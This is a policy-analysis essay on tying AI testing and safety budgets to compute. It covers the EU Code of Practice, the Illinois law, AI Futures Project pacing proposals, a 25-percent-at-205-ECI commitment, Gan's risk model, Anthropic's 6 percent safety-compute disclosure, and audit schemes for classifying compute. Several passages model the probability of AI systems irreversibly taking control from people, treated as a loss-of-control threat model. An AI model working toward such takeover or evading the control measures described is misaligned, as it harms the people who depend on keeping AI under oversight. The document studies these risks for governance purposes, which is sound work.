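Lawmakers can use training compute to decide which models need testing, or to decide how much testing each model needs. Let C be a model's training compute, T a threshold and B its testing budget. A threshold rule has the form

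B = 0 if C is below T, and B = R if C is T or more

where R is whatever the law requires of the models it covers. Under a scale, such as a fixed share, B rises with C.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and so needs the strictest treatment. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with a hundred times as much come under the same rules, and the Code's example of 20 business days applies to both. Any extra testing the larger model needs is due to its greater capabilities or risks.

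Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue threshold then determines which developers need an audit, so a company with $400 million in revenue could train the largest model in the world without needing one.

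| Rule | Who is covered | What it fixes about outside testing or audits | Does the amount rise with training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption | An evaluation before release, with 20 business days as an example | No |
| Illinois law | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | One audit a year | No |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | An auditor in place by 31 December 2026 | No |

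The Code mentions training compute in one other place, where it requires developers to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by training compute, time, inference compute or other measures. This resembles the early company rules that triggered tests when effective compute multiplied. The trigger points affect when a developer tests, but the lighter evaluations do not have to meet the Code's requirements on time, staff and compute.

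A fixed threshold still affects total testing, because more models cross it as training runs grow. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

The number of qualified evaluators may not grow as fast. Suppose 100 models a year need outside evaluation for each of the four risks that the Code always requires developers to assess: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At 20 business days per risk for each model, evaluation teams would have 8,000 days of work. If each team works 220 days a year, the EU would need about 36 teams. The exception for models that are no more dangerous than earlier ones would reduce this number, perhaps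 by a lot.

If the Commission raised the threshold so that only the ten most advanced models needed these evaluations, the same 36 teams could spend 200 business days on each risk instead of 20. Those models would get the extra time even though no rule tied the budget to training compute.

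## Proposals of 2026 for a minimum share of company compute

In 2026 several writers proposed a different kind of rule that would require a company to use a minimum share of all its compute for safety. These proposals cover all safety work and don't specify how much of it would be testing, so a company could meet a floor of 25 percent with a great deal of red-teaming or with hardly any.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered only compute the company had already secured, but a minimum share applies to whatever compute a company has at the time. If that amount doubles every six months, a constant share quadruples safety compute each year. A company's total compute is also much larger than one training run, because it includes the chips that serve customers. Suppose a developer uses 10 percent of its yearly compute to train its main model and 25 percent for safety. Testing would get 25 percent as much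 compute as the training run if it received 10 percent of the safety compute, and 2.5 percent as much if it received only 1 percent.

### Floors for safety research and for customers

The most detailed plan appeared in August 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group, which forecasts how AI will develop, wrote it a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. They had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The plan offers four options:

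- a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research
- a ban on using the newest models for AI research, for example those that finished training less than nine months earlier
- a ceiling on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors

A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and, eventually, at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building more capable models. The 70 percent minimum would account for most of the slowdown in capability research while letting companies keep earning money. The plan would also forbid companies to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, so that they could not use the customer share to advance capability research.

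A company could try to pass off capability research as safety research, and the AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very hard to detect. Much research serves both purposes, and the company knows more about it than the regulator does. The plan therefore has auditors check that the company has published the results of all work done with its safety compute, along with most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor.

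The minimum share for safety would start at about 5 percent, which the group considers low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. It would rise to about 25 percent once the publication rules seemed to work. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside non-profits that work on AI safety. The group offers 25 percent only as an example and does not estimate how much safety research is needed.

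A company may keep its best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, and the results may then be less applicable to the models people use. The plan would exempt some code from publication in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more.

This arrangement is less suited to testing than to other research. A published jailbreak helps anyone who wants to misuse the model, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. A company could ask for an exemption each time, but it would be easier to meet the minimum with research it can publish freely. Unless the rules dealt with this, a minimum share enforced through publication could draw compute away from red-teaming.

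### The group's own objection

The AI Futures Project considers a constant percentage worse than a well-run cap on risk. Limiting capability research to a constant share of compute provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the group would rather have it later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. A percentage also gives a company no particular reason to withdraw a model it has caught misbehaving, or to choose a safer design that costs more to run.

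Under the risk ceiling, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to disaster. In the group's example, full-speed AI development has a 75 percent chance of ending with AI systems irreversibly taking control from people. Regulation reduces this to about 40 percent, which allows each of three companies a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. The group stresses that it is highly uncertain about these numbers.

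A ceiling would determine the testing budget more than a floor would, because a company would have to test enough to convince the assessors. But the assessors' judgements would be hard to prove wrong. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A percentage of compute is cruder but easier to check.

In November, members of the group turned to measures that need less agreement about what safety research is. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies first report how they use their compute and let auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed adding a cap on capability research. It roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (in which AI systems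 rapidly improve themselves) by a year.

A cap on capability research doesn't guarantee any compute for safety, because a company can use all the freed compute to serve customers. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. The share for serving customers rises by 32 percentage points, while the share for research without significant capability benefits, which includes safety research, rises by 7. Testing could also count toward the cap, because the proposal treats work that improves both safety and capabilities as capability work, and developers often use the same evaluations to find dangers and to guide training.

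### A quarter of compute at 205 points

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a floor that depends on what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Companies would commit to using 25 percent of their compute for safety by the time models reach 205 points, and more as capabilities grow further. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

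The threshold comes from a comparison with nuclear power. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion. For AI, the post uses the hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, with losses of $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model. It then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 ECI points. From 169 to 205 is 36 points, so the increase in danger is

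2^(36/5) = 2^7.2, or about 147

Multiplying the Binance losses by 147 gives $441 billion to $882 billion, a range that includes the cost of Chernobyl. On these assumptions, AI at around 205 points would be about as dangerous as nuclear power, and AI companies should then use a similar share of their resources for safety. The post sets that share at 25 percent, the midpoint of a low-end estimate that nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of capital costs on safety.

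The next table shows how changing one assumption moves the threshold. The first row starts with a loss of about $4.8 billion, which reaches $700 billion at exactly 205 points.

| Assumption | Score at which losses reach $700 billion |
|---|---|
| Starting loss of $4.8 billion, doubling every 5 points | 205 |
| Starting loss of $3 billion | 208 |
| Starting loss of $6.3 billion | 203 |
| AI responsible for a tenth of a $6.3 billion loss | 220 |
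| Danger doubles every 4 points | 198 |
| Danger doubles every 6 points | 212 |
| Danger doubles every 10 points | 241 |

The exact size of the Binance loss makes little difference to the threshold. EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026) reports one tally of about $6.3 billion, slightly above the range in the post, and using that figure lowers the threshold by only two points. How much of the loss was due to AI matters more. Harrison (2026), in *Crypto survived cybersecurity awareness month… just*, calls the hack the biggest theft of any kind in history, but the amount stolen doesn't show what AI contributed. ptd describes it only as "arguably" the most damaging AI attack. The attackers may also have used a weaker model than GPT-6 Astra, in which case the count should start below 169 and the threshold should be lower.

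The doubling rate is the weakest assumption. A rise of 5 ECI points used to go with a doubling of the task length that models could complete, as measured by METR. The post treats this as a doubling of danger, which it acknowledges is heavily simplified. A thief who can work twice as long without help does not necessarily steal twice as much, because the loss also depends on what the target holds and how well it is defended. Danger can also rise in jumps, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network.

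If danger doubles every 6 points instead of 5, the threshold moves to 212. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task at about 210. A small error in the doubling rate would therefore delay the commitment until after the systems it should prepare for had arrived.

The nuclear comparison has other problems. The safety share is part of the capital cost of building a plant, and much of it pays for physical protection such as containment and backup cooling, which is closer to a model's safeguards than to red-teaming or research. Regulators also set safety requirements rather than a target for the share. Engineers design a plant that meets the requirements, and the percentage follows from what that costs. AI developers don't yet have such requirements, so adopting the same percentage wouldn't necessarily provide comparable safety.

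The two nuclear figures also refer to plants with different levels of protection. The $700 billion is the cost of the accident at Chernobyl, whose reactors lacked the full containment buildings that are standard in Western plants, while the 25 percent share is meant to represent better-protected plants. The worst loss so far is weak evidence of how often such losses occur. A regulator would want to know both the size and the frequency of losses before deciding how much protection is worth buying.

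A safety share cannot keep pace with danger for long, whatever its starting point. If the share doubled every 5 points, as danger does, it would rise from 25 percent at 205 points to 50 percent at 210 and 100 percent at 215. Any later schedule of increases would have to rise much more slowly than the danger it is meant to match.

ptd does not think 25 percent is enough, and says that asking for so little just before AI overtakes top experts looks like a bad joke beside the AI Futures plans. The post's case for the number is that companies might accept it and that the commitment would set a precedent for stricter ones. It could be a sensible first step even if the calculation is wrong, because the calculation is not the main reason to want a commitment. A capability score also avoids some of the weaknesses of training compute as a trigger, but it would need to include models that companies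 use internally and have not released.

### Gan's scenario

Gan asks what extra safety compute would achieve and who should give it up. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. At the start, a company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Gan assumed these shares rather than measuring them. The company's total compute doubles every six months.

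At each moment there is some risk of catastrophe, which in this model means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk comes from running a model at a given level of capability, so it accumulates with time. The rest comes from each increase in capability, however quickly it happens. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

risk at a given moment = (risk from time + risk from progress) × e^(−S)

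H is the risk summed over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, that probability is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's example.

Knowledge grows with s, the share of compute used for safety research. Compared with a 5 percent share, the rate of learning is

1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

In this model, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to dedicated compute. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by 21 percent, and raising it from 5 to 25 percent, the AI Futures floor, speeds it up by 62 percent.

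### Who gives up the compute

If the compute comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers receive less service until the period ends. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. However, the company also spends longer at each level, which adds risk, and customers wait longer for better models. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months.

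Safety compute can be taken from customers or from capability research. Which choice prevents more risk for each unit of service lost depends on whether customers can use the compute that capability research no longer needs when the period ends. If they can use it immediately, delay deprives them of a lot of service, and taking safety compute from customers is better. If they can't use it, taking safety compute from capability research is better. The two choices are equal when customers can use 63.5 percent of the company's compute after the period ends.

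Gan calculates that capability research becomes the cheaper source when it starts with more than 64 percent of compute, even if customers can use everything it frees. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from this that the compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent can include safety research and other internal uses. If these made up more than 9 percentage points, capability research might be below the 64 percent level.

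### From 75 to 51 percent

In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the company spread this evenly, it could raise safety research from 5 to about 15 percent of compute by cutting customers' share from 45 to 35 percent. Gan's better policy uses more of the safety compute early. It reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent and comes within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also cuts capability research.

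Some people consider 75 percent much too high, so Gan also starts from 25 percent, which the same policy reduces to 14 percent. H falls by a little under half in both cases, but the remaining probability depends heavily on the starting value.

These results come from a scenario and do not estimate how much risk a real policy would remove. The benefit depends most on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. With this value, a year of learning at the original 5 percent share cuts all later risk by about 64 percent. If companies learn much less than that from safety research, giving it extra compute will also achieve much less.

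The 40 percent came from the AI Futures Project, which used it to illustrate a different policy, a system of continuing risk assessments under which companies would change their models and safeguards as problems appeared. By applying it to a pause, Gan attributes the whole improvement to safety research and the time it gains. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the split, and that the danger ends when the period does.

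### Early time or late time

Gan's model can also be used to quantify the AI Futures Project's objection to constant percentages. If capability research falls from 50 percent of compute to 10 percent, the rise in capability takes about 28 months instead of 18. The 10 percent includes the 5 percent left by the floors and a similar benefit that the group assumes would leak from safety research. More than nine of the ten extra months come in the first half of the rise, although the second half carries three-quarters of the risk at full speed. The delay comes mostly in the first half because the company's compute keeps growing and later makes up for much of the smaller share.

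This fits the group's objection, but in Gan's model the early months are still valuable for safety research. The disagreement depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan assumes in the main scenario that stronger models make capability research up to ten times as fast but don't make safety research more productive. The AI Futures Project expects stronger AI to help with safety too.

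Gan shows that the advice to provide safety compute early, relative to what customers receive, would reverse if the productivity of safety research rose more than 3.16-fold over the period. Gan tested a threefold rise, just below that level. If safety research gained as much from stronger models as capability research does, its productivity would rise tenfold, and companies might do better to save more of their safety compute for later.

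### Share or amount

In the main scenario, learning depends on the share of compute that safety research receives, not the amount. After 18 months, a 5 percent share is eight times as much compute as at the start, but it produces knowledge no faster. A fixed amount becomes a shrinking share, so learning slows.

The table shows the rate of learning after 18 months, compared with the start, if the amount of compute mattered instead. It uses Gan's formula, except that the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the amount.

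| Budget for safety research | Learning depends on the share | Learning depends on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% share | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Constant amount, 5% at the start | 0.68 | 1.0 |

If the amount mattered, a company could keep learning at the original rate while its share fell from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. A constant share would almost double the rate. The 75 to 51 percent result could also change, because Gan would have to choose a new value for the productivity of safety research to match the 40 percent judgement.

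The case for providing safety compute early would also weaken. In the main scenario, the growth of compute alone lowers the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute by at least 10 percent a month. Gan shows that this effect disappears if the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of total compute. Some reason to start early would remain, because early knowledge would still protect against more of the remaining risk and serving customers would still become more valuable as models improved.

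Which assumption is better for testing depends on the test. A constant share of compute would allow more short tests each year. For the longest agent tasks, AISI's measurements imply that the number of tokens needed grows about as fast as compute in Gan's scenario, where compute grows fourfold a year. A constant share would then allow roughly the same number of attempts each year, or fewer if each token also took more compute.

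## Counting safety compute: Anthropic's disclosure and proposals for auditing it

A regulator can enforce a minimum share of compute for safety only if someone can count the compute used for it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of its own share, and in November several researchers proposed rules for logging, classifying and auditing such figures. Both cover all safety work, of which testing is only a part.

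### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared days after Amodei called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. It covers the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to this work. Anthropic also uses compute allocation to see where developers concentrate their efforts and how that changes.

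In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The article puts the safety share at about 12 percent within the R&D that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12 percent as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven work, whether or not that work concerned safety. 凤凰网's account is fuller and probably right.

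Anthropic considers the 6 percent a conservative estimate. It leaves out two uses of compute:

- work that improves both safety and capability
- the safety classifiers that screen conversations

The company adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort. A 20-person team studying how a model reasons might use less compute in a year than one training experiment uses in a week.

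Neither 凤凰网 nor EconoTimes reports where Anthropic counted evaluations and red-teaming, so the 6 percent figure can't be used to estimate the company's testing budget. It isn't an upper limit either, because Anthropic left out work that served two purposes, which could include tests that also help researchers improve a model.

A single week is also a short period to measure. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute and other R&D uses 94. If a training run that uses 40 of those 94 units ends and its chips sit idle, other R&D falls to 54 units. The safety share rises from 6 percent to 10 percent (6/60), even though safety research still uses 6 units.

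### Six percent of what?

Anthropic's percentage is a share of its R&D compute, while the minimum shares proposed in 2026 apply to all of a company's compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D, and by one estimate less than a third went to serving customers.

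If R&D accounted for two-thirds of the bill and the July share held throughout those six months, safety research would have used 6 percent of two-thirds, or 4 percent of all compute, at a cost of about $360 million. Anthropic would then meet the 5 percent floor that the AI Futures Project proposed as a starting point if the floor were measured against R&D compute, but not if it were measured against all compute.

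At this scale, many tests are too cheap to show up. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and 300 runs at that price would come to less than 0.001 percent of Anthropic's half-year bill. A company could publish the same compute split whether or not it ran those tests. Work by human red-teamers would hardly appear in the split.

### Log, classify, publish, check

Larsen and Dean propose a four-step standard procedure that would produce the "verified compute allocation disclosures" Lifland had called for a week earlier. They published it quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

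**Logging.** A company records every job that runs on its chips and the number of chip-hours it used. For an R&D job, the record also includes the owner, code and datasets, with links to any AI agent that started the job and to any other jobs that the job started. When a model answers a customer or an employee, the record includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the text is later used for training. The record of a monitoring job includes links to the work that the job monitors.

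The company converts the hours on its various chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The company also estimates its idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment it hasn't started using.

The ratio used to convert hours on one chip into hours on another can change testing's share of total compute. Suppose a company runs its tests for 100 hours on an H100 and trains a model for 100 hours on a newer chip. If an hour on the newer chip counts as two H100 hours, testing is 33 percent of the total. If it counts as four, testing is 20 percent. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

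**Disclosure.** The company publishes its compute split, perhaps every two weeks, explains its methods and estimates the error. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capability projects, weighted toward those that use more compute.

If all 30 sampled projects are correctly classified, the rule of three implies that capability work could still make up about 10 percent of the compute in that category. If the category accounts for 4 percent of the company's compute, the possible error is only about 0.4 percent of the total. This assumes a short description is enough to reveal a mistake.

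Lifland says an outside auditor checking the disclosure has to confirm both that the compute it can see follows the claimed split and that the company isn't using any other compute. Companies could misreport their figures deliberately or by giving themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

To discourage this, Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it somewhere with greater legal liability, such as a company's financial reports. They expect that liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves.

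They consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown against a company determined to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even against such a company. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent. That error may be tolerable for a cap meant to reduce capability research from more than 60 percent, but it would make a reported safety share of 4 percent almost meaningless.

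### A made-up company

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented split. The figures are not data from any company.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the text later used for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2 percent that feeds into training counts as capability compute, which brings that total to 66 percent. Non-capability R&D, which includes safety research, is 4 percent of all compute but 5.9 percent of R&D (4 out of 68). The R&D share is very close to Anthropic's 6 percent, and here again a company could truthfully report either share. If the safeguard classifiers also count as safety, the share of all compute doubles to 8 percent.

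Larsen and Dean count evaluations as internal inference, meaning the use of models inside the company, along with coding agents and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. They then divide internal inference into capability and safety work according to its effects, with no separate figure for testing. A reader of the published split could not tell whether the company had doubled its testing or stopped it. The underlying log would contain the evaluation jobs, so an auditor could total them, but only if someone asked.

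### The definition of capability activities

The line between capability work and safety work matters more than any other part of the accounting. Larsen and Dean count work as capability work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when it also improves safety. Elsewhere they describe non-capability R&D as having "minimal" effects on capability, and safety inference as having no significant effects on it. The difference is large for testing, because almost any test can teach a developer something useful about its model. Under the "any" standard, very little testing would count as safety work.

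Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition:

- Restricting the compute for capability activities must slow AI progress substantially.
- It must still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the restriction.
- Reasonable experts must mostly agree on which activities fall under it, even if they disagree about how much each one helps capability.

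Counting everything an AI company does as a capability activity would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield make exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, and because access for outside customers spreads both power and information about what models can do. Their exceptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would consider dropping these two if the definition proves too hard to apply.

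The proposal treats counting capability work as safety work as a worse error than the reverse. If capability research passes as safety work, the company can keep advancing its models under a cap that was supposed to slow them, and other companies learn that they can avoid the cap by relabeling their research. Counting safety work as capability work makes the cap stricter than intended, but the cap still slows progress. The proposal also ignores jobs that need little compute, since misclassifying one hardly changes the total.

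This is a sensible preference for a rule meant to slow AI development, but it can force companies to give up capability research in order to test. Suppose a company has a 15 percent cap on capability work, and its testing takes 4 percent of all compute. If the testing counts as capability work, only 11 percent remains for capability research, a loss of more than a quarter. If it counts as safety work, the company can take the compute from its customers' share and keep the full 15 percent for capability research. A company that wants to advance quickly would therefore have good reason to cut any test that counts as capability work.

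Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, consider a related problem with laws that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of compute. They want accounting standards that are hard to game but don't discourage companies from reducing risks. These aims conflict when the same computing job can serve both safety and capability. Companies could abuse a broad exemption for safety work, but a narrow one would penalise some genuine testing.

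Which way to err also depends on the rule. If the rule sets a minimum share for safety, a company gains by classifying as much work as possible as safety, so strict classification again prevents abuse. But strict classification also gives the company less credit for testing that helps build a more robust product than for research whose only use is safety. If a law applies above a compute threshold, the company would prefer to leave safety work out of the count.

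### Three jobs from one red team

A developer might test a model for dangerous hacking abilities, train an automated red-teamer to attack it, and then use the successful attacks to train its next model. Both labels could plausibly apply to each job.

| Job | Type of record in the log | Reason to call it safety work | Reason to call it capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the hacking test | Internal inference | The result determines which safeguards the model needs | Researchers learn which tasks the model fails and can train it on them |
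| Training the red-teamer | R&D | Its purpose is to find failures | The run produces a model that is better at a difficult skill |
| Training the next model on the attacks | R&D | The model resists more attacks | The work is part of building a better product |

The hacking test is the easiest to classify. If the developer uses the result only to decide on safeguards, the test has no significant effect on capability and counts as safety inference. If the training team also uses the result to choose between two versions of the model, the test is part of capability research, even if the model, questions and number of tokens are the same.

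The log would help if the test's transcripts later became training data, because it records whether text feeds into training, but not if a researcher only read the results and changed the plan for the next model. A company might also report a test as safety work in March and train on its transcripts in June, and would then have to correct a disclosure that was accurate when it appeared.

Training the red-teamer is harder to classify as safety or capability work. Larsen and Dean list "training more capable AIs" among the central examples of capability work, and an attacker that can plan, write programs and learn from its mistakes may well be more capable in other ways. Under Westover and Sheffield's preference for caution, the training run would count as capability work unless it qualified as a narrow safety activity. That would be hard to decide for OpenAI's GPT-Red, because its training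 run served several purposes.

Training the next model on the attacks would almost certainly count as capability work under Larsen and Dean's definition. The attacks may be a small part of the data in a much larger run, and the log records chip-hours for the whole run, so someone would have to estimate the attacks' share of the compute. A company could also call the work product development, because customers want an agent that doesn't leak their data. If Westover and Sheffield's exception for narrow product development applied, the compute would count toward neither a cap on capability work nor a minimum share for safety.

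The effect on a published ratio can be large. Suppose a company uses 4 percent of its compute for safety research with no other purpose, 1 percent for running tests, 3 percent for training a red-teamer and 2 percent for training on the attacks.

| What counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Only research with no other purpose | 4% |
| The same, plus running tests | 5% |
| The same, plus training the red-teamer | 8% |
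| The same, plus training on the attacks | 10% |

The company could report any of these figures without changing any jobs. Its testing budget is similarly uncertain, at 1 percent if it includes only running the tests and 4 percent if it also includes training the tester. The same problem would affect Gan's result that committing early to a constant share has little downside, because that result doesn't hold when safety work also advances capability.

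### Trends when the level is in dispute

One reply to these difficulties is that a company can keep its categories the same and publish the figures regularly. Even if outsiders disagree about whether the true safety share is 4 or 10 percent, they can see whether it is rising or falling. Let S be the true share, and suppose the company's method always captures the same fraction, m, of it. The reported growth from one year to the next is then

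(m × S₂) / (m × S₁) = S₂ / S₁

The fraction m cancels, so the trend is correct even though both reported levels are wrong. Anthropic's 6 percent could likewise help show a trend, and the company hopes to publish further measurements. It says it would expect the numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down.

The argument fails if m changes, and m probably will change for testing. Suppose a company's safety research with no other purpose stays at 4 percent of compute, while automated red-teaming that also helps to train its models grows from 2 percent to 8 percent. Under a strict definition, the reported share stays at 4 percent, although the true total has doubled from 6 percent to 12 percent. As developers replace human testers with trained attackers, more of their testing will have this double purpose, so strict accounting could show no growth in safety work while automated testing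 expands.

Publishing a strict and a broad total side by side would expose this. The strict total would include only work with no purpose other than safety, and the broad one would add everything else with a substantial safety benefit. If both rise, the company is almost certainly doing more safety work. If only the broad total rises, readers know to ask about the work that also serves other purposes.

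Detailed logs also let a company apply a new definition to old jobs. It could correct its categories in 2028 and recalculate the figures for 2027, which it couldn't do with only the published percentages. An auditor could also add up evaluation and red-teaming jobs separately and track that total over time, whether or not each job counts as capability work.

Comparing companies is harder than tracking one over time, because m can differ between companies even when it stays constant at each. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic describes its measurements as a prototype and says comparisons between developers need common methods and independent checks. The company plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor the figures. The evaluators could confirm that Anthropic applies its definition consistently, but its 6 percent would not be comparable with a figure from OpenAI or Google DeepMind unless those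 companies defined safety compute the same way.
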